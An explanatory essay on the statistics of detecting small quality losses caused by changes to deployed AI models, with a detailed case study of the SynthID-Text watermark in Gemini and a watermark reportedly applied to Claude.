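# Detecting small losses of quality from changes made to deployed AI models

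## What a small degradation is and how large a test must be to find it

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, takes in text and produces more text. Companies that offer such models to the public keep changing them, and the software around them, long after training has ended. Any such change is an intervention. Some interventions serve safety or transparency. A safety filter checks requests and answers and blocks those that might, for example, help someone build a weapon. A watermark shifts the model's word choices towards a pattern that software can later recognise, so that people can tell machine text from human text. Quantization saves money by storing or computing the model's numbers with fewer bits, so the same hardware can serve more users. A company that wants shorter or friendlier answers can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions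 that it places before every conversation, or use activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the numbers inside the model while it runs.

Any of these changes can unintentionally make a model's answers worse. A filter may block a harmless question about chemistry, lower-precision numbers may cause an error in a calculation, and an instruction to be brief may make the model leave out the most important sentence. A degradation is a fall in the quality of a model's outputs, or an unwanted shift in its behaviour, that an intervention causes. Users quickly notice a large degradation and complain, but a small one can be invisible in any single answer, because the reader doesn't know what the unchanged model would have written and the same model often words its answer differently each time. Finding a small degradation requires statistics over many answers, usually far more than people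 expect.

### Two harms with the same average

The same drop in an average score can come from a slight loss in every answer or a severe loss in a few. Suppose that graders score every answer from 0 to 100, and that the average falls by a tenth of a point after an intervention. Every answer may have become a tenth of a point worse, perhaps through slightly clumsier wording. Or one answer in a thousand may have fallen from 100 to 0, because a filter blocked it or the model lost track of the question halfway through, while the others stayed exactly as good.

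Few people would mind the thinly spread loss. The concentrated loss is more serious, at least at scale. A service that gives 100 million answers a day would ruin 100,000 of them, and probably not at random. For example, a filter that misclassifies questions about drug doses would repeatedly ruin answers for the same nurses and pharmacists, who are too small a share of users to change the average much.

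The two harms also need different tests. A loss spread thinly over all answers can be detected only by averaging over a great many of them. A loss concentrated in a few answers is easier to find by looking for ruined answers directly, in a sample large enough to contain some. If one answer in a thousand is ruined, a sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing none, while a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. For the same reason, a reviewer who reads 3,000 answers and finds none ruined can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below roughly one in a thousand.

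### From luck to sample size

The usual way to compare two versions of an online service is the A/B test. Software sends requests or users at random to the old version or the new one, and the company compares some outcome between the two groups, or arms. The method is routine: as Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, report, Microsoft alone runs 100,000 such tests a year. For a chatbot one convenient outcome is the thumbs-up share, meaning thumbs-up ratings as a fraction of all thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. (Whether a thumbs-up means that the answer was good is a separate problem.)

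If the old version has a true thumbs-up share of 70% and the new version is identical, the two arms still will not show exactly the same share, because chance decides which users and which questions land in each. The standard error is the typical distance that chance puts between an estimate and the true value. For a share p in n independent ratings it is √(p(1−p)/n), and for the difference between two arms with n ratings each it is √(2p(1−p)/n). With 33,600 ratings per arm, the standard error of the difference is about 0.35 percentage points.

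The other terms all build on the standard error. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two versions were really the same. By convention, analysts call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%, which for large samples means a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors. A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, and contains the effect sizes that are reasonably consistent with the data. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect that the test would detect with a stated power, usually 80%.

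Fix the significance level at 5% and the power at 80%, and a single line gives the necessary sample:

n ≈ 16p(1−p)/δ²

Here n is the number of ratings in each arm, p is the starting thumbs-up share, and δ (delta) is the minimum detectable effect, written as a fraction, so a tenth of a percentage point is 0.001. The variance of a single yes-or-no rating, which measures how much ratings scatter, is p(1−p). Kohavi and colleagues give the general form, n ≈ 16σ²/δ², where σ is the standard deviation of whatever the test measures.

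The 16 comes from requiring the measured difference to exceed 1.96 standard errors four times out of five. For that to happen, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors above this threshold, or 2.8 standard errors in all. Setting δ equal to 2.8 × √(2p(1−p)/n) and solving for n gives a factor of 2 × 2.8², or 15.7, which people round up to 16.

If 70% of ratings are thumbs-up, p(1−p) is 0.21, and 16 times that is 3.36. Detecting a fall of 0.1 percentage points therefore takes 3.36 / 0.001², or 3.36 million, ratings per arm (3.3 million with the unrounded multiplier of 15.7). Most users never rate a response. If we assume that users rate 1% of responses, the test needs about 330 million responses per arm.

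| Fall in thumbs-up share, from 70% | Ratings needed per arm | Responses needed per arm if users rate 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percentage point | 33,600 | 3.4 million |
| 0.5 percentage points | 134,400 | 13.4 million |
| 0.1 percentage points | 3.36 million | 336 million |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many ratings, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of ratings. Detecting an effect a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many.

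A real test of about this size can still be too small to settle whether a change had a small effect. Over six weeks, Kohavi and colleagues showed square buttons to 1.45 million visitors to the website of SeaWorld Orlando, a theme park, and rounded buttons to another 1.45 million. 47.13% of users clicked with square buttons and 47.21% with rounded ones, with a p-value of 0.20. By the formula above, the smallest difference the test could reliably find was about 0.17 percentage points, so nearly three million visitors were too few to tell whether rounding the buttons did nothing or changed the click rate by a tenth of a point. Such a small difference hardly matters to a theme park, and the test was large enough for its purpose, which was to check an earlier article's claim, based on 919 visits, that rounded shapes raise clicks by 55%. Kohavi and colleagues, who have together reviewed thousands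 of such experiments, report that in their experience the typical effect of a change to a website is under 1%.

A small test can miss a real fall in quality, and the significant differences it does find can be exaggerated or in the wrong direction. If the true fall is 0.1 points, the test in the top row of the table, with 33,600 ratings per arm, will find a significant difference about 6% of the time, barely more often than if the versions were identical. That difference must be at least 0.69 points, about seven times the true fall, because anything smaller would not be significant. About one in five of these significant results will show an improvement.

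By the same formula, a team needs far fewer responses if it looks for ruined answers directly, because the variance p(1−p) is close to zero for rare events and close to its maximum for a share like 70%. Suppose an intervention raises the rate of ruined answers from 1 in 10,000 to 11 in 10,000, a rise of 0.1 percentage points. If an automatic check can recognise these answers, about 10,000 checked responses per arm are enough to find the rise. If a ruined answer never earns a thumbs-up, the same harm lowers the thumbs-up share by only 0.07 points, and finding it through ratings takes nearly 7 million ratings per arm. The direct check requires somebody to know in advance what a ruined answer looks like.

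### Users, requests and what each choice hides

The calculations above assume that ratings are independent. But some users give a thumbs-up to nearly everything and others rate only when annoyed, so ten ratings from one user carry less information than ten ratings from ten users. If the company assigns each user to one arm of the test, it has to multiply the sample size by roughly 1 + (m−1)ρ, where m is the number of ratings per user and ρ is the correlation between two ratings by the same user. With ten ratings per user and a correlation of 0.3, both invented for illustration, the factor is 3.7, and the required sample grows from 3.36 million ratings to 12.4 million.

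An analyst who forgets this gets a standard error about half what it should be. With the same invented numbers, the analyst would find a significant difference between two identical versions 31% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Deng, Lu and Litz (2017), in *Trustworthy Analysis of Online A/B Tests*, warn against assuming independence that the way of assigning users doesn't provide. Kohavi and colleagues likewise note that an analysis that counts website visits needs a correction when the software randomizes by user.

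The company could instead randomize by request, sending each new question to either version at random. Deng, Longbotham and colleagues (2011), in *Choice of the Randomization Unit in Online Controlled Experiment*, found that for outcomes measured page by page, randomizing by page generally gives more power than randomizing by user. The same reasoning applies to chatbots, because a user who tends to give low ratings now rates answers from both versions, and that tendency cancels out when the versions are compared.

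Randomizing by request also cancels out harm that carries over from one request to the next. Someone who gets a bad answer on Monday may trust the product less on Tuesday and rate Tuesday's answers lower, whichever version wrote them. Ratings then fall in both arms, and the difference between them shrinks. Within a conversation the effect is more direct, because a poor answer from the new version becomes part of the old version's input. If people gradually leave the product, a test by request cannot show it at all, because every user belongs to both arms. To detect that kind of degradation, the company has to randomize by user, which requires a larger sample.

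The randomization also needs checking. Kohavi and colleagues describe an advertising study with a planned even split in which one design received 65,495 views and the other 83,331. The probability of so uneven a split arising by chance is about 1 in 10⁴⁶⁰, so something other than chance affected who saw which design, and they treat any such mismatch as a reason to distrust the result. Thumbs-up ratings can have a subtler version of this problem even when the software splits users evenly, because users decide whether to rate. If the new version makes annoyed users close the window without rating, the thumbs-up share can rise. The number of ratings in each arm is therefore worth comparing, as well as their average.

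### Looking before the end

The sample-size formula assumes that the analyst picks n, waits, and tests once. In practice people watch a dashboard. If they stop the first time the p-value drops below 5%, the rate of false alarms is well above 5%, because each check is another chance for random variation to push the p-value below that threshold.

Statisticians have known from clinical trials for decades that repeatedly checking accumulating data produces more false positives. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes how McPherson showed that ten looks at the data raise a 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20%. His remedy was to plan the number and timing of the looks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each. For ten looks, a threshold of 1.07% at each keeps the overall rate at 5%.

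People can check a web dashboard as often as they like during a test. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) reports that continuous checking can more than double the false-positive rate within 10,000 observations, and that someone willing to wait forever is certain to reach "significance" even when there is no difference. The paper gives the example of a test in which both arms got the same page, yet the dashboard still crossed the 95% line at one point.

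Johari and colleagues propose a p-value that stays valid however often the user checks the results and whenever they decide to stop. After each observation, the software calculates how probable the data are if the versions differ, averaged over a range of plausible differences, and divides that by how probable the data are if the versions are the same. It declares a difference only once this ratio reaches 20 (for a 5% threshold). If the versions are the same, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the test runs. A large degradation pushes the ratio past 20 early, so the company can pull the change quickly. But the method requires stronger evidence at any given moment than an ordinary test, so a degradation near the limit of what the test can find will take longer to show. A commercial testing platform with thousands of clients adopted the method in January 2015.

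Most writing about peeking concerns people who hope to find an effect. A team that wants to ship an intervention hopes to find none, so it is tempted to stop before the test can detect harm. Early in any test the standard error is large and almost nothing is significant, so a team that stops as soon as it has "seen no harm" can stop almost whenever it likes. Setting a minimum sample size beforehand helps with this problem, but correcting for false alarms does not.

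### Using what users did before

When a test can't collect enough ratings, the analyst can instead reduce the noise in them. Alex Deng and colleagues published the best-known technique in 2013 under the name CUPED, for "controlled-experiment using pre-experiment data". Much of the scatter in ratings comes from lasting differences between people, which a user's earlier ratings partly reveal. So the analyst takes each user's average rating during the test and subtracts a multiple of the difference between that user's earlier average and the earlier average across all users. Because users are assigned at random, the two arms' earlier averages differ only by chance, so the subtraction doesn't bias the comparison. It removes the part of the chance difference between the arms that earlier ratings predict. If r is the correlation between users' earlier and current averages, the best multiple leaves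 a fraction 1−r² of the variance, and the necessary sample shrinks to the same fraction of its original size.

How much CUPED helps depends on how often users rate. Suppose again that any two ratings by one person have a correlation of 0.3, which is an invented figure. For a user with ten ratings before the test and ten during it, r is about 0.81, and the adjustment removes about two-thirds of the variance. For a user with one rating in each period, r is 0.3, and the adjustment removes 9%. For a new user, who has no earlier ratings, it removes nothing. If most ratings come from people who rate only occasionally, CUPED will not make up for a sample that is a hundred times too small.

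Research on advertising shows that small effects can be hard to detect even with good data and very large samples. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 randomized experiments with large American retailers and financial firms, each with hundreds of thousands of people in both arms. They could link individual people to their purchases, and they adjusted for past purchases much as CUPED does, but the effects were small relative to the noise. A typical campaign cost 14 cents per person and had to raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a 25% return. Sales averaged $7 per person, with a standard deviation of $75. By the general formula, detecting that the advertisements had any effect would take about 735,000 people per arm. Lewis and Rao calculated that an experiment on 200,000 people in total would miss the effect of such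 a campaign 74% of the time.

It is harder to tell whether a campaign was worth its money, and only three of the 25 experiments had enough power to distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) report a median confidence interval for the return more than 100 percentage points wide, and say that an informative experiment can easily need more than 10 million person-weeks of data.

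A small fall in thumbs-up share is even harder to detect than the effect of the profitable campaign. The campaign's 35 cents are 0.47% of a standard deviation, while a fall of 0.1 points from 70% is 0.22% of one and so needs over four times the sample. AI companies with hundreds of millions of users may well have a sample that large, though most advertisers don't. But it has to come from a randomized test, not a before-and-after comparison. Lewis and Rao calculate that if an advertiser aims its campaign at people who were only 10% more likely to buy anyway, a plain comparison of those who saw the advertisement with those who didn't is off by 600 times the true effect. Similarly, suppose that programmers give a chatbot a thumbs-up 75% of the time and other users do so 69% of the time. If programmers' share of the ratings drops by two percentage points because a holiday has started, the overall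 thumbs-up share falls by 0.12 points without any change to the model.

### Failing to find a loss and showing that it is small

A null result, a test outcome with no statistically significant difference, can occur even when a real difference exists. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995), a one-page note for doctors, criticizes the common mistake of reading a null result as "there is no difference". One of its examples is a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference that its own investigators considered worthwhile. It found no significant difference, and the investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage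 points. In another example, only five of 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack found a significant benefit. Pooling the trials showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%, but the null results had delayed recognition of this for years.

Altman and Bland also say that whether a suspected harm is worth investigating depends on how serious it is and how many people are exposed to it. A change to a widely used AI model exposes many people, even when the suspected harm is slight.

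A p-value can provide evidence against the claim of no difference but never for it, however large the sample. Halsey (2025) explains this to biologists in *Saying 'no' with confidence* and recommends confidence intervals and equivalence tests for showing that no meaningful effect exists. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out every difference, in either direction, that is big enough to matter. With an intervention, only a loss of quality is worrying, so the company can use the one-sided version, called a non-inferiority test. It fixes a margin before it sees any data, such as a loss of 0.5 points in thumbs-up share. It then calculates the 95% confidence interval for the loss, and the new version passes only if the whole interval lies below the margin.

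In a test with 134,400 ratings per arm, the interval extends about 0.35 points to either side of the estimate. If the observed loss is 0.1 points, the interval runs from a gain of 0.25 to a loss of 0.45, and the new version passes. If the observed loss is 0.2 points, the interval reaches a loss of 0.55, and the new version fails. Neither difference would be statistically significant in an ordinary test. With 3.36 million ratings per arm and the same observed loss of 0.2, the interval would run from a loss of 0.13 to a loss of 0.27. The new version would then be significantly worse than the old one but still pass, because the loss is smaller than the maximum the company said it would accept.

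The sample size for a non-inferiority test comes from the same formula, with the margin in place of δ, provided that the true loss is zero. If the true loss is half the margin, the test needs four times as many ratings for the same 80% chance of passing, because the gap between the true loss and the margin is half as large. A small test therefore tends to fail a harmless intervention, so a team that wants to report "no difference" does best with a lot of data, whereas under an ordinary significance test it does best with little.

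Bayesian statistics draws the same distinction by comparing two hypotheses. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data if there is no effect, divided by their probability if there is one. *Replication of null results* treats a factor well above one as evidence of absence and a factor near one as absence of evidence. Suppose a test shows exactly no difference between the arms, and the two hypotheses are "no effect" and "a fall of 0.1 points". With 33,600 ratings per arm, the Bayes factor is 1.04, which is almost no evidence either way. With 3.36 million per arm, it is about 55.

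The margin is a matter of judgment about how much worse the answers may get in return for a safer or cheaper model. Whoever runs the test has to choose it beforehand, because anyone who has already seen the interval can choose a margin just beyond its end. Small losses can also add up across tests. If a company makes ten interventions in a year and tests each against the previous version with a margin of 0.5 points, it could pass every test and still lose almost 5 points by December. Keeping a small share of users on the January version would expose the total loss, since a 5-point loss can be detected with about 1,300 ratings per arm.

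## Google's live test of watermarked text in Gemini

In October 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method for watermarking text from Google's Gemini chatbot, along with a live test of whether the watermark made answers worse. Across about 20 million responses, users' ratings showed no significant difference between watermarked and unwatermarked text. Anthropic cited this result in August 2026 when it announced a watermark for its Claude models. But the ratings could easily have missed a loss of a few tenths of a point. A mathematical property of the method is a better reason to think the watermark is harmless, though that property also has gaps.

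### How the watermark picks words

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) introduced SynthID-Text, which changes how the software draws tokens but does not change the model itself.

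The software first runs the last four tokens and a secret key through a hash function. The result is a seed, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same key and four tokens. From the seed, the software derives several scores for every token, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. It then holds a knockout tournament. It draws a batch of candidates using the model's own probabilities, so a likely word may appear several times, and pairs them at random. In each pair, the candidate with the higher first score survives, and ties are broken at random. The software then pairs the survivors and compares their second scores, and so on until one token remains.

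Sebastian Raschka (2026), who writes about machine learning, illustrates the scores with a sentence that begins "The weather today is cold and". The model gives "grey" a probability of 50%, "overcast" 30%, "gloomy" 15% and "cloudy" 5%. The seed gives "grey" the scores 1, 0, 1; "overcast" 0, 1, 0; "gloomy" 0, 0, 1; and "cloudy" 1, 0, 0.

A three-round tournament needs eight candidates. Suppose the draw produces four copies of "grey", three of "overcast" and one of "gloomy". In the first round, "grey" has a score of 1 and the other two words have 0. Two greys beat two overcasts, the other two greys meet each other, and the last overcast beats the gloomy on a coin toss. That leaves three greys and one overcast. In the second round, the overcast beats a grey because "overcast" has the higher second score, and the other two greys meet each other. In the final, "grey" wins with a third score of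 1 against 0 and becomes the next word.

Another draw with the same seed could end differently. If a token has probability p and score g before a round, and q is the combined probability of all tokens that score 1, then its probability after the round is

p(1 + g − q)

Applying this three times gives each word's chance of winning the whole tournament.

| Next word | Scores | Model's probability | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
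| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| grey | 1, 0, 1 | 50% | 72.5% | 62.7% | 82.4% |
| overcast | 0, 1, 0 | 30% | 13.5% | 25.2% | 7.9% |
| gloomy | 0, 0, 1 | 15% | 6.8% | 5.8% | 7.7% |
| cloudy | 1, 0, 0 | 5% | 7.3% | 6.3% | 2.0% |

Anyone with the key can recompute the scores and average them over a text. Unwatermarked text averages about 0.5. In the example, watermarking raises the expected average from 0.50 to 0.61, a difference that is clear evidence only over a few hundred words. When the model is almost certain of the next token, nearly all the candidates are identical, so the tournament has little effect on which token is chosen. Factual answers and code therefore carry a weaker mark.

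Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Drawing 2³⁰ candidates, about a billion, for every word would be impractical, but software can apply the formula to the list of probabilities instead. On Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google, 30 rounds made text generation 0.57% slower.

### What non-distortion leaves open

Averaged over the random seed, each token keeps the probability that the model gave it, a property called single-token non-distortion. Every token scores 1 for half of the seeds, so g and q both average ½ and the formula returns p on average. The increase in "grey" from 50% to 82% is therefore offset by decreases under other seeds.

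The watermark preserves each word's average probability only when each match has exactly two candidates. Suppose there is one round and two possible words, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. Half the time their scores are equal and nothing changes. A quarter of the time only the likelier word scores 1, and it loses only if both candidates are the other word, so it wins 99% of the time. In the remaining quarter only the other word scores 1, so the likelier word wins only if it fills both places, which happens 81% of the time. The average is exactly 90%. With three candidates per match, the 99% becomes 99.9%, the 81% becomes 72.9%, and the average falls to 88.2%. The less likely word therefore appears more often than the model's 10% probability. Dathathri and colleagues call such settings distortionary, and offer them for cases where easy detection matters more than some loss of quality.

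Single-sequence non-distortion is a stronger property that applies to whole responses. If the same four tokens recur within a response, they produce the same seed and the same tilt, which can make the model repeat phrases in a loop. So the software keeps a list of the contexts it has used and samples without the watermark when one recurs. Averaged over keys, every possible response is then exactly as likely as it would be without the watermark. Google chose this setting for Gemini. If the property holds, the expected thumbs-up share is the same with and without the watermark, so comparing single responses could not reveal an average loss, however large the sample.

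The guarantee does not cover several responses taken together. If someone dislikes an answer and asks again, the prompt and key are the same, so the tournament favours the same words. In the example, two attempts continue with the same word 37% of the time without the watermark and 69% with it. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge some loss of diversity between responses. *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that some loss is unavoidable when keys repeat, because a watermark that preserved the joint probabilities of several responses would leave no signal to detect. Giving every response its own secret key would avoid repetition, but the detector would have to try all the keys, and human text would match one by chance more often as the number of keys grew. Google's software can also store contexts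 across many responses, but this takes more computation and makes the watermark somewhat harder to detect.

The guarantee is also an average over keys, whereas a company may use one key for a long time. Suppose that at some point in an answer the model gives the right drug name a probability of 90% and a similar-sounding wrong one 10%. Ordinary sampling gives one user in ten the wrong name. With 30 rounds of watermarking, almost everyone whose answer reaches that point gets the same name, which is the right one under roughly nine keys in ten and the wrong one under the rest. Over many phrases the gains and losses cancel, so the average doesn't change. But the errors now repeat for people who ask the same thing, and asking again doesn't help.

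### What 20 million responses could show

Google sent a random fraction of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Users could give any response a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Dathathri and colleagues compared about 20 million responses from the two models and reported each kind of rating as a fraction of all ratings received. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark, and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was significant, and both were "well within the 95% confidence intervals".

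How much this rules out depends on how many of the 20 million responses received a rating. The main text of the paper gives neither that number nor the width of the intervals. If each version produced 10 million responses and 70% of ratings were positive, the standard formulas give these possibilities:

| Share of responses that users rated | Ratings per version | 95% interval for the difference | Minimum detectable effect |
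| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | ±1.3 points | 1.8 points |
| 1% | 100,000 | ±0.4 points | 0.6 points |
| 10% | 1 million | ±0.13 points | 0.18 points |

If users rated 1% of responses, the data would be compatible with anything from a loss of 0.39 points to a gain of 0.41. The watermark would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.5 points but fail one with a margin of 0.3. A true fall of 0.1 points would have had about an 8% chance of producing a significant result, and detecting it reliably would have required over 30 times as many responses.

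If the whole loss came from ruined answers, and users always gave these a thumbs-down but rated them no more often than other answers, the interval would be consistent with a watermark that ruins one answer in 180. Users may well be more likely to rate an answer that annoys them. If they are ten times as likely to rate a ruined one, the test is more sensitive, and the interval is consistent with only one ruined answer in 1,800. Nobody has proposed a way for SynthID-Text to ruin so many answers, but the ratings alone don't rule it out.

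The observed difference is smaller than a test of this size would usually produce. If users rated 1% of responses, each version received 100,000 ratings, and the standard error of the difference is 0.2 points. Two identical versions would then come within 0.015 points of each other only about 6% of the time. The small difference may be due to chance, or users may have rated more than 1% of responses. The result is weak evidence that they rated more, and Google could confirm this or rule it out by publishing the number of ratings.

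The two reported differences are also inconsistent with each other. If every rating is either a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, the two shares add up to 100%, so any rise in one must equal the fall in the other. Ordinary rounding can't turn equal and opposite differences into 0.01 and 0.02 points, unless the true difference is exactly halfway between them. The percentages may instead be relative, though this is a guess. If the thumbs-up share rose by 0.006 points from 70%, and the thumbs-down share fell by the same amount from 30%, the relative changes would be a rise of 0.009% and a fall of 0.02%, which round to the published figures. Or the researchers may have divided by all responses instead of all ratings, which would let the two rates move independently. But the paper states the opposite, and with 10 million responses per version, a fall of 0.02 points would then have been significant unless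 users gave a thumbs-down to several percent of all responses. Under any of these readings, the observed difference is tiny, and the uncertainty around it matters much more.

The test was also limited because Google randomized by query. If the system treated a request to regenerate an answer as a new query, the request may have gone to the other version. Half of such requests would then have avoided the loss of diversity, which is the only drawback the theory predicts.

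Google's other tests were smaller. Raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers from Gemma 7B to 3,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of questions that call for simple explanations several sentences long. They judged grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness and overall quality, and showed no significant preference on any of the five. Comparing answers to the same question removes the variation between questions, but a test with 3,000 pairs can still miss a small preference. With one judgment per pair and no ties, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a preference of about 52.6% to 47.4%. A watermark that made one answer in 20 clearly worse and didn't affect the quality of the rest would produce roughly that preference.

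Dathathri and colleagues also report no significant difference on standard automated benchmarks or in perplexity, a measure of how improbable text is according to a model. Perplexity is probably the most sensitive of these tests for checking that the software implements the method correctly. It can be measured at every token, whereas most responses are never rated, and a sampler that chose unlikely words too often would raise it quickly. But it doesn't show whether an unlikely word is just a synonym for a likelier one or makes the text false.

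The paper concludes from these four results that non-distortionary SynthID-Text "causes no loss in text quality". *Watermarking* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI companies' compliance with European marking rules, says more cautiously that the live test showed no statistically significant degradation in the reported feedback. The ratings alone support only this more cautious claim, because concluding that there is no loss also requires the mathematics.

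### Claude's watermark

A provision of the European Union's AI Act that took effect on 2 August 2026 requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that by then about 190 organizations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, had signed a voluntary code of practice that accepts watermarking as one way to comply. Anthropic's announcement caused the largest public dispute so far about text watermarks. Users complained that watermarking would damage code in particular, and some cancelled their subscriptions.

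Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (14 August 2026) describes the watermark as a version of SynthID-Text with no practical effect on quality. The page cites Google's live test and side-by-side study. It also reports that Anthropic's internal testing found no impact on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text, but it gives no sample size, measure or margin, so readers can't tell how small a loss those tests could have detected. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists watermark support for models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, everywhere the company offers them. Nemecek and colleagues report that users can't switch the watermark off.

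Google's ratings are evidence about Gemini as Google ran it in 2024, with Google's watermarking key and the questions Gemini's users asked. They would not reveal an error in Anthropic's code. They are also weak evidence about a service with a different mix of work. If programming made up 2% of the rated responses, a 5-point fall in its thumbs-up share would have lowered the overall share by 0.1 points, far less than the test could detect if users rated 1% of responses.

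The mathematical guarantee transfers much better. The formula works for any list of probabilities, whichever model produced it, so a correct implementation with two candidates per match is non-distortionary for Claude as it is for Gemini. Anthropic explains the idea with a game of Monopoly in which the players read their moves from the digits of pi, starting at a randomly chosen place, instead of rolling a die. The game is just as fair, but somebody who knows the digits can recognise it afterwards. (The comparison also illustrates the loss of diversity: if two games start from the same digit, they have the same rolls.)

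The guarantee holds only if the deployed system meets its conditions. Anthropic's statement that the watermark changes only the source of the randomness implies a non-distortionary setting. But Nemecek and colleagues point out that no outsider can inspect the configuration, and that evidence about a family of watermarks is not evidence about a particular deployment. They ask companies to release matched outputs from the deployed model, with and without the watermark. Anthropic could also test the sampler directly by running it under thousands of keys and checking that each token's frequency matches the probability the model assigns it. This test would require few resources and be far more precise than counting users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

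Anthropic also says that the watermark isn't applied where the output has to be exact, so it should have a negligible effect on code. This is true when the model is nearly certain. But the tournament uses only the model's probabilities, which can be as close for a correct variable name and a wrong one as for "grey" and "overcast". Ordinary sampling would sometimes pick the wrong name too, so the average doesn't change, but under a fixed key nearly everyone may get the wrong name at that point.

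No public tool can switch the watermark off in Claude or Gemini, so Nemecek and colleagues tested Google's open-source version on two open-weight models, which anyone can download. On prose, adding the watermark changed quality no more than changing the random seed did. On code, it lowered correctness by three percentage points on one model and by too little to measure on the other. In theory, a non-distortionary setting causes no loss of quality on average, so the three-point drop could be due to chance, an unlucky key or the settings used. *TextSeal* (2026), which introduces a different watermark, similarly found no significant average loss across 12 benchmarks but a drop of one to two points on two programming tests. The paper attributes the drop to small omissions in formatting, with the reasoning intact. One of the two tests, HumanEval, has only 164 problems, so a two-point drop is about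 three problems.

### Readers who could not spot the watermark

In *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke tested the complaints with an online quiz. For each of ten questions, he had an open model, Qwen3-30B, write three responses, one of them watermarked with SynthID-Text, and asked readers to pick out the watermarked one. Guessing would give an average score of 3.33 out of 10.

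The first 278 participants averaged 3.92 out of ten, more than six standard errors above the average expected from random guessing. Scores had a second peak at six because the watermarked response was option A in six of the ten questions, so anyone who clicked A every time scored six. The high average was therefore not evidence that readers could detect watermarks. Goedecke reshuffled the answers, and the next 73 participants averaged 3.40, with a 95% interval from about 3.1 to 3.7. That is compatible with guessing and also with a small ability to tell the difference.

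By the time of a later update, the quiz had around 4,700 responses and an average of 3.44. That is only one more correct answer than guessing would give for every nine or so participants, but with that many people the difference is nearly five standard errors. Goedecke suspects it comes from people who always click A, who would now score four. About one participant in six would have to do this to account for the whole excess. The peak at six in the first round suggests that about one in eight did, so his explanation is plausible. A more serious problem is that all the participants saw the same ten questions, so for judging whether watermarks in general are visible, the sample size is closer to ten than to 4,700. If readers tend to suspect the longest answer, and the watermarked answer happened to be the longest in four questions instead of three, the average would stay above guessing even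 with thousands more participants.

The quiz is evidence against the idea that watermarking makes models choose bizarre words, since readers would probably notice those when comparing three answers side by side. It doesn't show that quality is equal, because Goedecke asked readers which response had a watermark, not which was better or whether the facts were right. An answer with the wrong drug dose can read as smoothly as one with the right dose. Ten watermarked answers would also probably not include a failure that affects one answer in a hundred.

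### Watermarks that do change the answers

Other watermarks, and other settings of SynthID-Text, have measurable drawbacks. Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) tested two older designs in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*. KGW, named after its inventors' initials, uses the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into a green and a red list, and distorts the probabilities by raising the model's scores for every green token. The Gumbel watermark adds key-dependent noise to the log-probabilities and picks the token with the highest total. Like SynthID-Text in Gemini, it preserves the distribution of a single response when averaged over keys.

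Both watermarks lowered scores on a truthfulness test in all four main models, KGW more than Gumbel. Their effect on refusals varied by model when Verma and colleagues tested 680 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, refused more of them, with reported increases of 14.2% under KGW and 43.5% under Gumbel. Qwen2-7B refused fewer, but it also gave more unsafe answers to harmful requests. Averaging refusals across models would have hidden part of these changes because they went in opposite directions.

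The Gumbel result is surprising because a watermark that preserves the probability of every response should also preserve the probability of a refusal. Verma and colleagues argue that the watermark makes sampling less random and so changes how each response develops. The use of a fixed key may be a more specific explanation. A chat model's input often ends with the same few formatting tokens, whatever the user asked. If the watermark computes its seed from those tokens and a fixed key, every response starts with the same noise. If that noise makes "Sorry" more likely, refusals rise across all topics. Under another key, they might fall. This is a conjecture, but it would reconcile the measurement with the theorem, and it would apply to any watermark that computes its seed from the last few tokens, including SynthID-Text. A company that changed its key would then need to measure refusals again.

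Verma and colleagues also found that truthfulness and safety largely return to their earlier levels if the software generates two to four watermarked responses and a second model, trained on human preferences, picks the best. The standard Gumbel watermark gives the same response every time, so they had to add randomness to it, and the modified version no longer preserves the model's probabilities.

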